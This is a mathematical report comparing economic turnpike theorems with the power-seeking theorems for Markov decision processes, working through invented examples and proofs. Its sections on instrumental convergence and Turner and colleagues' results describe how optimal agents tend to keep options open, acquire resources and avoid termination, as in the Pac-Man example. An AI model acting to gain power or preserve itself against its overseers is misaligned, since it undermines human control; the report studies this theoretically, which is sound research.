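# Turnpike theorems and power-seeking theorems for Markov decision processes: a comparison of the proofs

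## The two kinds of theorem and how they came to be compared

A turnpike theorem is a result from the mathematical theory of economic growth. It applies to planners who start with the same stocks of goods but want to hold different stocks at the end. If the planning period is long enough, their best plans nearly coincide in all but a limited number of periods. A power-seeking theorem is a result about decision problems of the kind used to model artificial agents. In certain environments, for at least half of the goals in a suitably defined family, the agent does best by taking the action that leaves it more options.

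Both kinds of theorem describe what planners with different goals have in common, so it is natural to compare them, but the similarity is loose. A turnpike theorem covers every goal in its class and counts periods of time, while a power-seeking theorem counts goals.

### A growing economy and its turnpike

The original turnpike theorems use a model of economic growth that John von Neumann published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945. An economy has n goods and m activities. Each activity uses some goods at the start of a period and produces goods at the end of it, and a planner can run it at any scale. When activity j runs at unit level, the amount of good i it uses is the entry in row i and column j of the input matrix A, and the amount it produces is the same entry of the output matrix B. A list x gives the level of each activity, and a list p gives the price of each good. The model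 treats labour as a good produced by activities that consume food, housing and so on, and it includes no natural resources that could run out.

An equilibrium consists of levels x, prices p and a growth factor α that meet these conditions:

- Bx ≥ αAx. Output of every good is enough to run all activities at α times their present level next period.
- pB ≤ αpA. No activity makes a profit, once its inputs carry interest at the factor α.
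- pBx > 0. The economy produces something with a positive price.

Multiplying the first line by p and the second by x gives pBx = αpAx, so the activities in use exactly break even. Von Neumann proved under mild assumptions that an equilibrium exists and that α is the largest factor by which all stocks can grow together. The proportions of goods that allow growth by this factor form the von Neumann ray, and the equilibrium prices are its support prices.

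A small economy, invented for this report, illustrates this. It has two goods, corn and tools, and three activities, each of which needs one unit of corn and one tool.

| Activity | Corn after one period | Tools after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 | 2 |
| Corn-heavy | 3 | ½ |
| Tool-heavy | ½ | 3 |

At prices of ½ each, a unit of any activity costs 1. The balanced activity returns goods worth 2, and the other two return goods worth 1.75. So α is 2, the balanced activity breaks even, and the others make a loss.

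Two planners each start with one unit of corn and one tool and plan for ten periods. One values only the final amount of corn, and the other only the final number of tools. Every activity needs matched pairs of corn and tools, and no activity returns more than four goods from one pair, so the number of pairs can at most double each period. The corn planner's best plan is therefore to run the balanced activity nine times, which gives 512 pairs, and then the corn-heavy activity once, which gives 1,536 units of corn. (Staying balanced to the end would give 1,024, and switching one period earlier would give only 384, because tools would run short.) The tool planner also runs the balanced activity nine times, then the tool-heavy one, so the two plans differ only in the last period, as they would if they lasted a thousand periods.

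Radner proved the general result for planners who care only about the final state in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (1961). The theorem uses a tolerance, which is how far the economy may stray from the von Neumann ray and still count as near it. For any starting stocks, target and tolerance, there is a number N such that the best plan for that target is outside the tolerance in at most N periods. N can depend on the starting stocks, the target and the tolerance, but not on the length of the plan. The bound does not restrict when these periods fall, although in the corn and tools economy they fall at the end.

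The theorem holds for every target in a broad class. Roughly, a target must give some value to the stocks on the ray, and it cannot value only goods whose support price is zero. Radner also assumes that every mix of activities off the ray makes a loss at the support prices, because his proof adds up those losses.

### Markov decision processes and the power-seeking theorem

The power-seeking theorems use a different model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state.

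Another made-up example is an MDP with five states: a start, a dead end, a junction, north and south. From the start, the agent can go left to the dead end, where it stays forever, or right to the junction. From the junction it must go to north or south, and it then stays there forever. No move involves chance.

Goals enter as rewards. A running reward is one that the agent collects at each step, according to the state it is in. Suppose the dead end pays 1 per step, north pays 1.2, and the other states pay nothing. Which way is better depends on how the agent weighs delay. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value, and the agent maximises the total

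R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where sₜ is the state at step t and R the reward there (with chance in the picture, the expected total). For γ = 0.9, going left is worth 9 and going right and then north is worth 9.72. For γ = 0.5 the values are 1 and 0.6, so the impatient agent goes left. The switch comes at γ = 5/6. An average-optimal policy drops discounting and maximises long-run reward per step, so what happens on the way to the final resting place has no weight. By that standard right beats left, 1.2 to 1.

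A plan with a fixed number of moves can also have a terminal reward, which the agent collects once, for the state in which the plan ends. Suppose the terminal reward is 2 for the dead end and 0 for every other state, with no discounting. In a ten-move plan, going left is worth 11 and going right is worth 9.6. In a twenty-move plan, going left is worth 21 and going right is worth 21.6. Going right is better whenever the plan has eighteen or more moves. Radner's planners receive only a terminal reward, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern running rewards and plans without an end.

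*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which later writers cite by its 2021 publication date, contains the central power-seeking results. It counts goals by taking any reward function and rearranging which states get which rewards. The full set of rearrangements is the orbit of that reward function. In the five-state example, the rewards are 1.2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and there are 20 distinct ways to assign them. For an average-reward agent, going right is strictly better under 12 of these, going left is strictly better under 6, and 2 are ties. Going right is better more often because it leads to two resting places, while going left leads to one.

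The theorem generalises that tally. Suppose that swapping some states in pairs turns the set of options after one action into part of the larger set after another, as swapping the dead end with north does here. Then, under some conditions on how the two sets relate to the rest of the environment, the action with more options is optimal for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit. The proof uses the swap to match each reward function that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger.

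"At least half" is weaker than the everyday sense of "most" because it allows an even split, though Turner and colleagues also show that some orbits have a strict majority when the larger set contains a useful extra option. They weight every rearrangement equally, but note that in practice people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

The result has two main versions. The first holds at every discount factor, but the copy must match the whole course of events, including the states that the agent only passes through. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy, and the five-state example lacks them because the right-hand route has a junction and the left-hand route has none. The second version, for average-optimal policies, applies much more widely because it compares only recurrent state distributions, the long-run shares of time that policies spend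 in each state. One of the paper's examples is the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. Death leads to a single final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run patterns, so for most ways of assigning reward an average-optimal player does not die at once.

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state, roughly, as the best value an agent can get from that state onward, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. A companion result is that, under similar conditions, the action with more options also tends to lead to states of higher POWER.

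### Two separate histories

The turnpike theorem began as a conjecture. According to *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s* (Chu, 2021), von Neumann's 1945 article inspired the economist Paul Samuelson's first turnpike paper, a 1949 memorandum for the RAND Corporation that was not published until 1966. The name came in 1958, when Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow compared the von Neumann ray to a toll road in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. A driver may do best on side roads for a short trip, but for a long trip the turnpike is worth a detour. Their theorem covered paths near the ray in a two-sector model, and its proof had a gap.

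Radner's 1961 article, the third part of *Prices and the Turnpike* in the *Review of Economic Studies*, removed the restriction to nearby paths. His obituary from the Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory (SAET, 2022) quotes the view that Samuelson's conjecture became a theorem only with this article. McKenzie's *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (1963) then dealt with economies in which many mixes of activities break even at the support prices. In these economies, the best plans approach a whole face of the set of production possibilities, of which the ray is only one part.

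The meaning of "turnpike" changed in these years. Spear and Young (2013), in *Two-Sector Growth, Optimal Growth, and the Turnpike*, trace the change from Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow's version to Tjalling Koopmans and Lionel McKenzie's, in which the planner maximises utility summed over the whole plan rather than only the value of the final stocks. The fixed ray also became less essential. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, let production possibilities change over time and found that, under suitable convexity conditions, long efficient paths stay close to each other most of the time, though the turnpike itself is hard to compute.

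Power-seeking theorems grew out of a philosophical claim about artificial intelligence called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, would help with a very wide range of final goals, so agents with quite different goals would pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists attempts to formalise the claim, the earliest by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015. Turner and colleagues describe their 2021 work as the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument beyond MDPs and optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). How much these results show about real AI systems is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*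 (2026) argues that the 2021 theorem does not support the catastrophic conclusions some people draw from instrumental convergence.

Turner and colleagues connect the two literatures in a single sentence of their related work, where they remark that turnpike theory studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal and cite McKenzie's 1976 survey, *Turnpike Theory*. They list this as an example of convergence, alongside the repeated evolution of flight and image-recognition networks that all learn to detect edges. No theorem in the main text builds on it. The word "tend" also covers two different ideas. In Turner and colleagues' usage, an action tends to be optimal when it is optimal for most reward functions, but a turnpike is where the best plan for each single target spends most of its time. McKenzie's model is closer to their setting than Radner's in one way, since it belongs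 to the later line of work in which utility builds up over the whole plan, much as running rewards do. Unlike an MDP, which has fixed transition probabilities and allows for chance, McKenzie's model can change from one period to the next and leaves out uncertainty.

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the sentence. A brief search of preprints and the wider web found no later work that formally links the two kinds of theorem, though some may exist. Some work on each side has come closer to the other. *Turnpike Theorems for Markov Games* (2012), by Vassili Kolokoltsov and Wei Yang, gives turnpike results for Markov models. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default* (2025) studies instrumental convergence in finite decision trees with utility over final outcomes, a setting closer to that of Radner's planner than one with an endless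 stream of running rewards.

### What to compare

The two theorems differ in what varies. In Radner's theorem, the value placed on final stocks varies, and the conclusion holds for each admissible valuation. In the power-seeking theorem, the assignment of rewards to states varies, and the conclusion is that at least half of the reward functions in an orbit favour more options. This doesn't determine whether a particular reward function is one of them.

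The horizon also plays a different role in the two theorems. Radner's bound may not restrict a short plan, because N may exceed the number of periods, but it becomes more restrictive as the plan lengthens. The power-seeking theorem has no final date. Its closest analogue of a longer horizon is a discount factor closer to 1, and its most widely applicable version concerns the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, where only long-run average reward matters.

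The two examples also differ in whether a planner can undo a choice. In the corn and tools economy, a planner who runs the corn-heavy activity in the first period by mistake ends up with a quarter of the largest possible final stock, but can switch to the balanced activity in the next period. In the five-state MDP, an agent that goes left can never reach north or south.

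## The turnpike proof: prices, value losses and a comparison path

Radner's proof tracks the total value of the economy's stocks at the support prices. In each period this value can grow by a factor of at most α, and it grows more slowly whenever the plan is off the turnpike. A plan that is off the turnpike too often ends with stocks worth so little that the planner would have done better with balanced growth. Economists call this the value-loss method. SAET's obituary of Radner attributes much of the acclaim he received to the proof's elegance.

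Another invented version of the corn and tools economy has rounder numbers. Each activity again needs one unit of corn and one tool. Only relative prices matter for the equilibrium, so both goods can have a price of 1, and the inputs to one unit of any activity are then worth 2.

| Activity | Corn produced | Tools produced | Value of output | Growth in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 4 | × 2 |
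| Corn-heavy | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | × 1.8 |
| Tool-heavy | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | × 1.8 |

As before, α is 2 and the balanced activity is the turnpike.

### Support prices limit every plan

Let y_t be the stocks after t periods, with y_0 the starting stocks, and let x_t be the activity levels in period t. The planner uses the stocks y_t as inputs for the next period, so y_t = Ax_{t+1}. These stocks must come from production in period t, so y_t ≤ Bx_t, with strict inequality for any good the planner throws some of away.

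At the support prices no activity makes a profit, which means that pB ≤ αpA. So, for any plan at all,

p·y_{t+1} ≤ pBx_{t+1} ≤ αpAx_{t+1} = α p·y_t.

Over T periods, p·y_T ≤ α^T p·y_0. In the example, a planner who starts with one unit of corn and one tool has goods worth 2. After ten periods the stocks can be worth at most 2,048, whichever activities the planner uses.

### The value-loss lemma

Radner's assumption that every mix off the ray makes a loss is not enough for the proof, because a planner might find mixes with smaller and smaller losses and stay off the turnpike indefinitely at little total cost. The value-loss lemma closes this gap. For every tolerance ε there is a number δ below 1 such that any mix x′ whose proportions differ from the turnpike mix by at least ε satisfies

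pBx′ ≤ δα pAx′.

So in every period outside the tolerance, value grows by a factor of at most δα.

When the list of activities is finite, the lemma has a short proof. It considers all mixes whose levels add up to 1 and which are at least ε away from the turnpike mix. Every mix in this set makes a loss, so its inputs must have some value, and we can divide the value of its output by α times the value of its inputs. This ratio changes continuously with the mix, and the set is closed and bounded, so some mix attains the largest ratio. Because that mix makes a loss, its ratio is below 1 and can serve as δ.

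In the example, suppose the planner puts a share s of the corn and tools into the two unbalanced activities and the rest into the balanced one. Value grows by a factor of 2 − 0.2s, so δ is 1 − 0.1s. This makes δ 0.9 in a period when all the inputs go into the unbalanced activities, and 0.99 when a tenth of them do.

The lemma also holds for some technologies with infinitely many activities. *The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem* (Panek, 2021) states it for an economy in which production processes can be scaled and added together, nothing can be produced without inputs, goods can be thrown away, and the set of possible processes is closed. The paper measures distance by the proportions of the inputs and writes the limit on growth as α minus a positive number, which is equivalent to multiplying α by a factor below 1 (for example, 2 − 0.2 = 2 × 0.9).

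The proof needs a further condition when the technology changes over time. Panek (2020), in *Almost “very strong” multilane turnpike effect in a non-stationary Gale economy*, points out that a process could stay at a fixed distance from the turnpike while its efficiency rose towards the maximum. He therefore assumes that, for each distance, the proportional loss never falls below some positive level. In an invented example without this condition, being off the turnpike reduces the stocks' value by a quarter in the first period, a ninth in the second, a sixteenth in the third, and so on. The share that survives is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never drops below one half. A planner who could accept losing half the value could then stay off the turnpike forever.

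### A plan that the best plan must match

The lemma gives the value lost by leaving the turnpike. To show that an optimal plan cannot incur this loss very often, the proof compares that plan with another.

Suppose the starting stocks include some of every good. The planner can throw away whatever is out of proportion and keep a bundle y on the von Neumann ray. The comparison path runs the turnpike activity from y, which multiplies the bundle by α each period, so the planner can finish with at least α^T y. If the starting stock is one unit of corn and one tool, y is the whole stock. If it is five units of corn and one tool, the planner first throws away four units of corn.

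The proof requires only that the comparison path is feasible, because the best plan must do at least as well as any feasible path. In the example, the comparison path is not the best plan for a corn planner. It gives 2^T units of corn, and switching to the corn-heavy activity in the last period would give 50% more.

Free disposal makes the path easy to construct, but not all turnpike theory depends on it. *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) studies a model without free disposal.

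### The inequality that bounds the periods off the turnpike

Let ρ(z) be the value that the planner's target gives to final stocks z. In the oldest version of the problem, the planner wants goods in fixed proportions, such as three units of corn for every tool, and ρ(z) is the number of complete sets that z contains. More generally, the proof needs three properties:

- Doubling all final stocks doubles ρ. (Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree 1.)
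- ρ is positive on the von Neumann ray.
- With the support prices scaled up or down as necessary, p·z is at least ρ(z) for all stocks z.

Emil Panek's article in Economics and Business Review (2019) requires the planner's utility to be continuous, concave and increasing, and to meet these three conditions. For a planner who wants complete sets, the third condition is easy to meet. It is enough to choose any good in the set with a positive support price and scale prices until the amount of that good in one set costs at least 1. Stocks that contain ρ(z) complete sets then cost at least ρ(z).

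Now let y_0, …, y_T be the best plan, and let τ be the number of periods in which it is outside the tolerance. Then

α^T ρ(y) ≤ ρ(y_T) ≤ p·y_T ≤ δ^τ α^T p·y_0.

The left-hand term is the planner's value for the comparison path, which the best plan must at least match. The middle inequality links the target to the prices. On the right, value grows by at most δα in each of the τ periods outside the tolerance and by at most α in each other period.

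Dividing the two ends by α^T gives

δ^τ ≥ ρ(y) / (p·y_0).

Since δ is below 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as τ grows, while the right side is a fixed positive number. In terms of τ,

τ ≤ ln(p·y_0 / ρ(y)) / ln(1/δ).

The bound on the number of periods off the turnpike does not depend on the length of the plan. The comparison path and the upper limit on value both grow by the factor α each period, so the ratio between them is the same for plans of every length. Each period off the turnpike lowers the upper limit, bringing it closer to the value of the comparison path.

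The proof uses the plan's optimality only once, to show that the plan does at least as well as the comparison path. So the same bound holds for any plan that does at least as well as balanced growth. A plan that achieves only half as much as balanced growth satisfies a similar bound, with ρ(y) replaced by ½ρ(y).

### How tight the bound is in the example

The corn planner starts with one unit of corn and one tool, so p·y_0 is 2. The comparison bundle contains one unit of corn, so ρ(y) is 1. With both prices at 1, the value of any stocks is at least the amount of corn in them, as the proof requires. (At the earlier prices of ½, three units of corn and 0.6 of a tool would be worth only 1.8, so the prices have to be scaled up.)

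The bound is therefore 0.9^τ ≥ ½. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, the plan can have at most six fully unbalanced periods. The best plan has one, because it switches to the corn-heavy activity only in the last period, as in the earlier version of the economy. This gives 3·2^(T−1) units of corn.

For a ten-period plan with τ = 1, the four terms of the inequality are 1,024, 1,536, 1,843.2 and 1,843.2. The last two are equal, so the value-loss lemma adds no slack here. The slack comes from the comparison path, which never switches to corn, and from the prices, which assign value to tools that the planner does not want.

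The comparison path can be improved by switching to the corn-heavy activity at the end. The prices can also be tied more closely to the target, because corn never makes up more than five sixths (3/3.6) of the value of output. The effect of each change, calculated for this report, is as follows.

| Comparison path | Limit on corn in final output | Resulting condition | Most unbalanced periods allowed |
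|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced throughout | Its whole value | 0.9^τ ≥ 0.5 | 6 |
| Balanced throughout | Five sixths of its value | 0.9^τ ≥ 0.6 | 4 |
| Corn-heavy in the last period | Its whole value | 0.9^τ ≥ 0.75 | 2 |
| Corn-heavy in the last period | Five sixths of its value | 0.9^τ ≥ 0.9 | 1 |

The limit of four is exact for a planner who only needs to match balanced growth. This planner can split the inputs equally between the corn-heavy and tool-heavy activities for three periods, which multiplies both stocks by 1.8 each period, and still finish about 9% ahead of balanced growth by using the corn-heavy activity at the end. With a fourth split period, the plan does worse than balanced growth.

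A stricter tolerance loosens the bound. If a period counts as off the turnpike when at least half of the inputs go into unbalanced activities, the basic argument allows up to 13 such periods. If the threshold is a tenth of the inputs, it allows up to 68, and if it is a hundredth, up to 692. These bounds hold for plans of any length, but a bound of 692 doesn't restrict a plan of only a hundred periods.

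### What the target does and what the technology does

The input and output matrices alone determine α, the support prices, the von Neumann ray and, for a given tolerance, δ. The target enters the final bound only through the ratio of p·y_0 to ρ(y), with the prices scaled to suit the target. A corn planner and a tool planner therefore have the same turnpike, and changing the target can change only the bound on how many periods they spend away from it.

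Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, singles out two of his conditions as the most restrictive: the target must be homogeneous, and every mix off the ray must make a loss. The second condition fails in flat technologies, where other mixes also break even (see a later section).

The theorem needs some condition like homogeneity, which excludes targets that can be fully met. For example, a planner might want five units of corn and have no use for more. Splitting the inputs equally between the two unbalanced activities in every period yields 1.8^T units of corn after T periods, which is more than five once T is at least 3. This plan is then optimal, but it is never on the turnpike. The proof fails here because the comparison path's value to the planner stops growing at 5, so α^T no longer cancels.

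Radner's theorem allows the number of periods off the turnpike to depend on the target. A short argument, worked out here, removes this dependence when every good has a positive support price and the planner never regards more of a good as worse. Given final stocks z, let λ be the largest of the ratios z_i/y_i, which compare the amount of each good in z with the amount in the comparison bundle. Then z has no more of any good than λy has, so homogeneity gives ρ(z) ≤ λρ(y). Let m be the value, at the support prices, of whichever good in y is worth least in total. The good with the largest ratio is worth at least λm on its own, so p·z ≥ λm. Combining the two,

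ρ(z) ≤ ρ(y) · (p·z)/m.

Applied to the final stocks y_T, this replaces the middle inequality of the proof. The unknown ρ(y) then appears at both ends and cancels, which leaves

δ^τ ≥ m / (p·y_0).

This bound does not depend on the target. In the example, m is 1 and p·y_0 is 2, so the limit of six fully unbalanced periods applies to every planner of this kind, whether they want corn, tools, any weighted sum of the two, or sets in any fixed proportion. Panek's 2021 conditions guarantee that all support prices are positive. If some good had a price of zero, m would be zero and the argument would give no limit.

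### When the periods off the turnpike occur

Panek's theorems restrict the timing, which Radner's bound leaves open, once a plan has reached the turnpike.

In the 2021 article, the planner wants to reach a given list of stocks as soon as possible. Panek proves that if the fastest plan lands exactly on the von Neumann ray at some date before the last two, it stays there, except perhaps in the final period. The theorem requires the fastest plan to be unique. It also requires that, relative to the proportions on the ray, the planner wants at most α times as much of one good as of any other.

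The proof compares the fastest plan with one that stays on the ray until it has enough of everything. The limit on lopsidedness ensures that, one period before it finishes, this second plan has no more of any good than the planner wants. The desired stocks are therefore worth at least as much as the second plan's stocks at that date. If the fastest plan had left the ray even once, its final stocks would have lost some value, and they could be worth as much as the desired stocks only if the second plan finished just as early. Both plans would then be fastest, which contradicts the assumption that there is only one fastest plan.

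The exception for the final period matters if a planner in the corn and tools economy wants 1,200 units of corn and 600 tools. Balanced growth gives only 1,024 of each good after ten periods, so it takes eleven. The planner can finish in ten periods by using balanced growth for nine, which gives 512 of each good, and then putting half of these into the corn-heavy activity and half into the balanced one. This gives 1,280 units of corn and about 666 tools. Other splits also work, so the fastest plan is not unique. Panek also has a version of the theorem for this case, which guarantees that at least one of the fastest plans stays on the ray until the final period.

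The 2020 article deals with changing technology and a planner who values final stocks at the support prices of the last period. Under Panek's conditions, these prices never rise after the plan reaches the turnpike, and their total fall is small compared with the value lost in a single period beyond the tolerance. The price changes could not make up for even one such departure, so the plan stays close to the turnpike until at least the period before last.

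### Planners who value consumption

In the 1960s, Hiroshi Atsumi, David Gale and McKenzie adapted the method to planners who add up utility from consumption over the whole plan. In their version, the value losses are also added up.

With stocks and utility measured per person, let u\* be the highest utility that the economy can sustain from one period to the next, and k\* the stocks that sustain it. There are support prices p\* such that any feasible period, with utility u, starting stocks k and final stocks k′, satisfies

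u + p\*·(k′ − k) ≤ u\*.

Running down stocks can raise utility above u\* for a while, but the lost stocks are worth at least as much as the gain. In periods when the path is outside the tolerance, a value-loss lemma lowers the right side to u\* − d, where d is a fixed positive number.

Adding up T periods, of which τ are outside the tolerance, gives total utility of at most Tu\* + p\*·(k_0 − k_T) − τd. For comparison, suppose the economy can reach k\* in s periods, with total utility U on the way, and then stay there. If there is no requirement on final stocks, the best plan must do at least as well as this, so

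τd ≤ su\* − U + p\*·(k_0 − k_T).

The right side is bounded above as T increases, because final stocks never have negative value. So the number of periods off the turnpike again has a bound independent of T. Each such period subtracts d from value here, whereas in Radner's proof it multiplies value by δ. Taking logarithms of Radner's inequality turns his losses into a sum too.

A comparison path can follow the turnpike only if the economy's stocks can get there, so the argument depends on which stocks the economy can reach. McKenzie's 1976 survey builds its turnpike theorems on a definition of "reachable" stocks, and its proofs do not require an optimal path of balanced growth to exist. The sum above gives every period's loss equal weight. Discounting, which a later section covers, gives later losses less weight.

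The planner's goal matters more here than in Radner's theorem because the stocks k\* depend on the utility function. Planners who want to consume different things can therefore have different turnpikes. The preferences of a planner who values only final stocks don't affect the path in this way. Applying the value-loss argument to MDPs leads to a similar distinction between running and terminal rewards.

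## The power-seeking proof: matching option sets and permuting rewards

The turnpike proof compares two plans for a fixed target, while the power-seeking proof uses the swap described earlier to compare two reward functions in a fixed environment.

The full argument applies to a slightly larger version of the earlier five-state MDP, which is also an invented example. From the start, the agent can go left to a corridor and then to the dead end, or right to the junction and then to either north or south. Once it reaches the dead end, north, or south, it stays there forever.

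### Options as patterns of visits

An option in this proof is the whole pattern of future visits that a policy produces. Let e(s) be a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. Turner and colleagues define the visit distribution of a policy as

f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

where sₜ is the state at step t. If moves involve chance, each term is an expected value. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of the policy is f(γ)·r, which multiplies the discounted visits to each state by that state's reward and adds up the results.

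The six-state MDP has three visit distributions from the start:

| Route | Start | Corridor | Dead end | Junction | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | γ | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then north | 1 | 0 | 0 | γ | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| Right, then south | 1 | 0 | 0 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

An option is non-dominated if it is the only optimal option for some reward function at some discount factor. All three routes are non-dominated. An agent that can stay in either of two neighbouring states can also alternate between them forever, but alternating is dominated because settling in the state with the higher reward is always at least as good. For any reward function, at least one non-dominated option is optimal, so the proofs can ignore the dominated ones.

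### Copies, orbits and the meaning of "most"

One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some states in pairs turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger. This rearrangement, φ, is an involution, meaning that applying it twice restores the original order. In the six-state MDP, φ swaps the corridor with the junction and the dead end with north, which turns the left route into the route through north.

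The same φ also rearranges rewards. If r is a reward function, φr swaps the rewards of the corridor and the junction, and so on for the other states φ moves. The orbit of r also contains rearrangements produced by other permutations.

Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" compares two quantities, g₁ and g₂, that depend on the reward function. The first is at least as large as the second for most reward functions if, in every orbit,

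number of members with g₁ > g₂ ≥ number of members with g₁ < g₂.

They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, in which ties count for neither side. A single orbit with the opposite majority would refute the claim.

### The matching argument

Suppose the agent has only two actions, a and a′, and φ turns every option that follows a′ into one that follows a. Let V_a(r) be the value of the best option after a when the rewards are r, and define V_a′(r) in the same way.

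Moving visits and rewards together leaves value unchanged, so an option x is worth as much under r as φx is worth under φr. Every φx is available after a, which gives

V_a′(r) ≤ V_a(φr).

This inequality holds for all reward functions, so we can also apply it to φr. Since φ undoes itself, the result is

V_a′(φr) ≤ V_a(r).

Now suppose that r strictly favours a′, so that V_a(r) < V_a′(r). Putting the three inequalities together,

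V_a′(φr) ≤ V_a(r) < V_a′(r) ≤ V_a(φr).

So φr strictly favours a. Applying φ again recovers the original reward function, so φ sends different reward functions to different ones. Every orbit therefore has at least as many members that strictly favour a as members that strictly favour a′.

In the six-state MDP, one orbit consists of the six reward functions that give one state a reward of 1 and the others 0. Going left is better if the rewarded state is the corridor or dead end, and going right is better if it is the junction, north or south. The two are equal if it is the start. The swap matches the corridor with the junction and the dead end with north, leaving south unmatched. So going right is better for three of the reward functions and going left for two, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

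Unlike the turnpike proof, this argument does not measure how much value the agent would lose by choosing the other action, so a reward function that slightly favours right counts as much as one that strongly favours it.

### Why the swap has to undo itself

The second inequality in the proof depends on φ being its own inverse. An invented example shows that the conclusion can fail for other rearrangements. Two actions lead by chance to one of three states, X, Y and Z, where the agent then stays:

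| Action | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Chance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a′ | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| a | 60% | 0 | 40% |

Replacing X with Y, Y with Z and Z with X turns the first row into the second, but the two actions are not equivalent. Suppose one of the three states has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. Action a is better if the reward is at X, and a′ is better if it is at Y or Z, so a′ is better in two of the three cases. No set of pairwise swaps turns the first row into the second.

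### POWER

Turner and colleagues base POWER on the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A plain average of the optimal value from a state would include the reward for being there already, which the agent cannot affect, and would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1. They correct for both:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value for the reward function R, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. The factor in front makes POWER a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onward, with weights that add up to 1.

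They work out three cases in which every state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

| Choices from the state | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay forever (a terminal state) | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Stay, or alternate with a neighbour where the agent cannot stay | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | about 0.588 |
| Stay, or move to a neighbour and stay there | 2/3 | about 0.667 |

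The average of one uniform draw is 1/2, and the average of the larger of two is 2/3. With two permanent options, the agent gets the larger reward at every future step. In the intermediate case, it can get the larger reward at odd steps but must be back in the original state at even steps. The discounted weights of the odd and even steps are in the ratio 1 to γ, which gives the formula in the table.

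These values depend on the distribution. If only the terminal state gives reward, that state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare POWER across the orbit of a distribution, the set of all distributions obtained by permuting the states. A single known reward function counts as a distribution that gives it probability 1.

Proposition 6.6 shows that if the options from a state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options from a state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount factor. The proof uses the matching argument, with each value replaced by its average over the distribution. The result compares only two states at a time. Even if s ranks at least as high as s′ for most distributions, and s′ ranks at least as high as s″ for most distributions, the two rankings need not hold together for most distributions.

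### Proposition 6.9: all discount factors

Proposition 6.9 applies the argument to a choice between two actions, a and a′. If the visit distributions that follow a contain a copy of those that follow a′, two conclusions hold, each under its own extra condition.

- **Higher POWER.** For most distributions, the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high after a as after a′. The condition is that the agent cannot return to its present state after taking a′.
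- **More often optimal.** For most distributions, a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal. The condition is that the agent can reach the states behind a and a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an action with the same transition probabilities, in its present state.

The POWER claim requires that the agent cannot return to the original state after taking a′. Policies here always choose the same action in the same state, so the options listed for a′ include only policies that choose a′ on every visit to the original state. If the agent could return, it could choose a different action there, and the next state's POWER would include these extra options. The claim needs no such condition for a, because omitting some of the options after a can only understate the POWER of the state it leads to.

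The optimality claim needs its condition because a third action might affect the two matched actions unequally. Suppose a′ leads to W or X with equal chances, a leads to Y or Z with equal chances, and the agent stays wherever it lands. If only one of these four states gives reward 1, each action is best in two of the four cases. Now add an action that leads to Y for certain. It replaces a as the best action when Y has the reward, so a′ is best in two cases and a in only one. The swap still matches the options after a′ with those after a, but it changes the new action's options.

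Both claims hold for γ from 0 to 1, with the endpoints defined as limits. If a also has a non-dominated option that is not a copy of one available after a′, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, a has a strict majority in some orbit. Turner and colleagues show this with distributions in which each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution. Permuting the states leaves such a distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member, and "most" means only that a is more likely than a′ to be optimal.

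The original five-state MDP contains no such copy, because only the right-hand route passes through an intermediate state. Suppose its five rewards are −1, −3, −9, −27 and −81 in some order, and γ is ½. Apart from the reward at the start, going left is worth the dead end's reward, and going right is worth the average of the junction's reward and the better of the rewards at north and south. Of the 120 possible arrangements, left is better in 70 and right in 50. The bad rewards are so much worse than the others that passing through the junction often loses more reward than the choice between north and south gains. An average-reward agent ignores the junction's reward, so right is better for it in 80 arrangements and left in 40.

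### Theorem 6.13: average reward

The average-reward version uses recurrent state distributions, which come from multiplying the visit distributions by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1. In the five-state MDP, these distributions put all their weight on the dead end if the agent goes left, and on north or south if it goes right.

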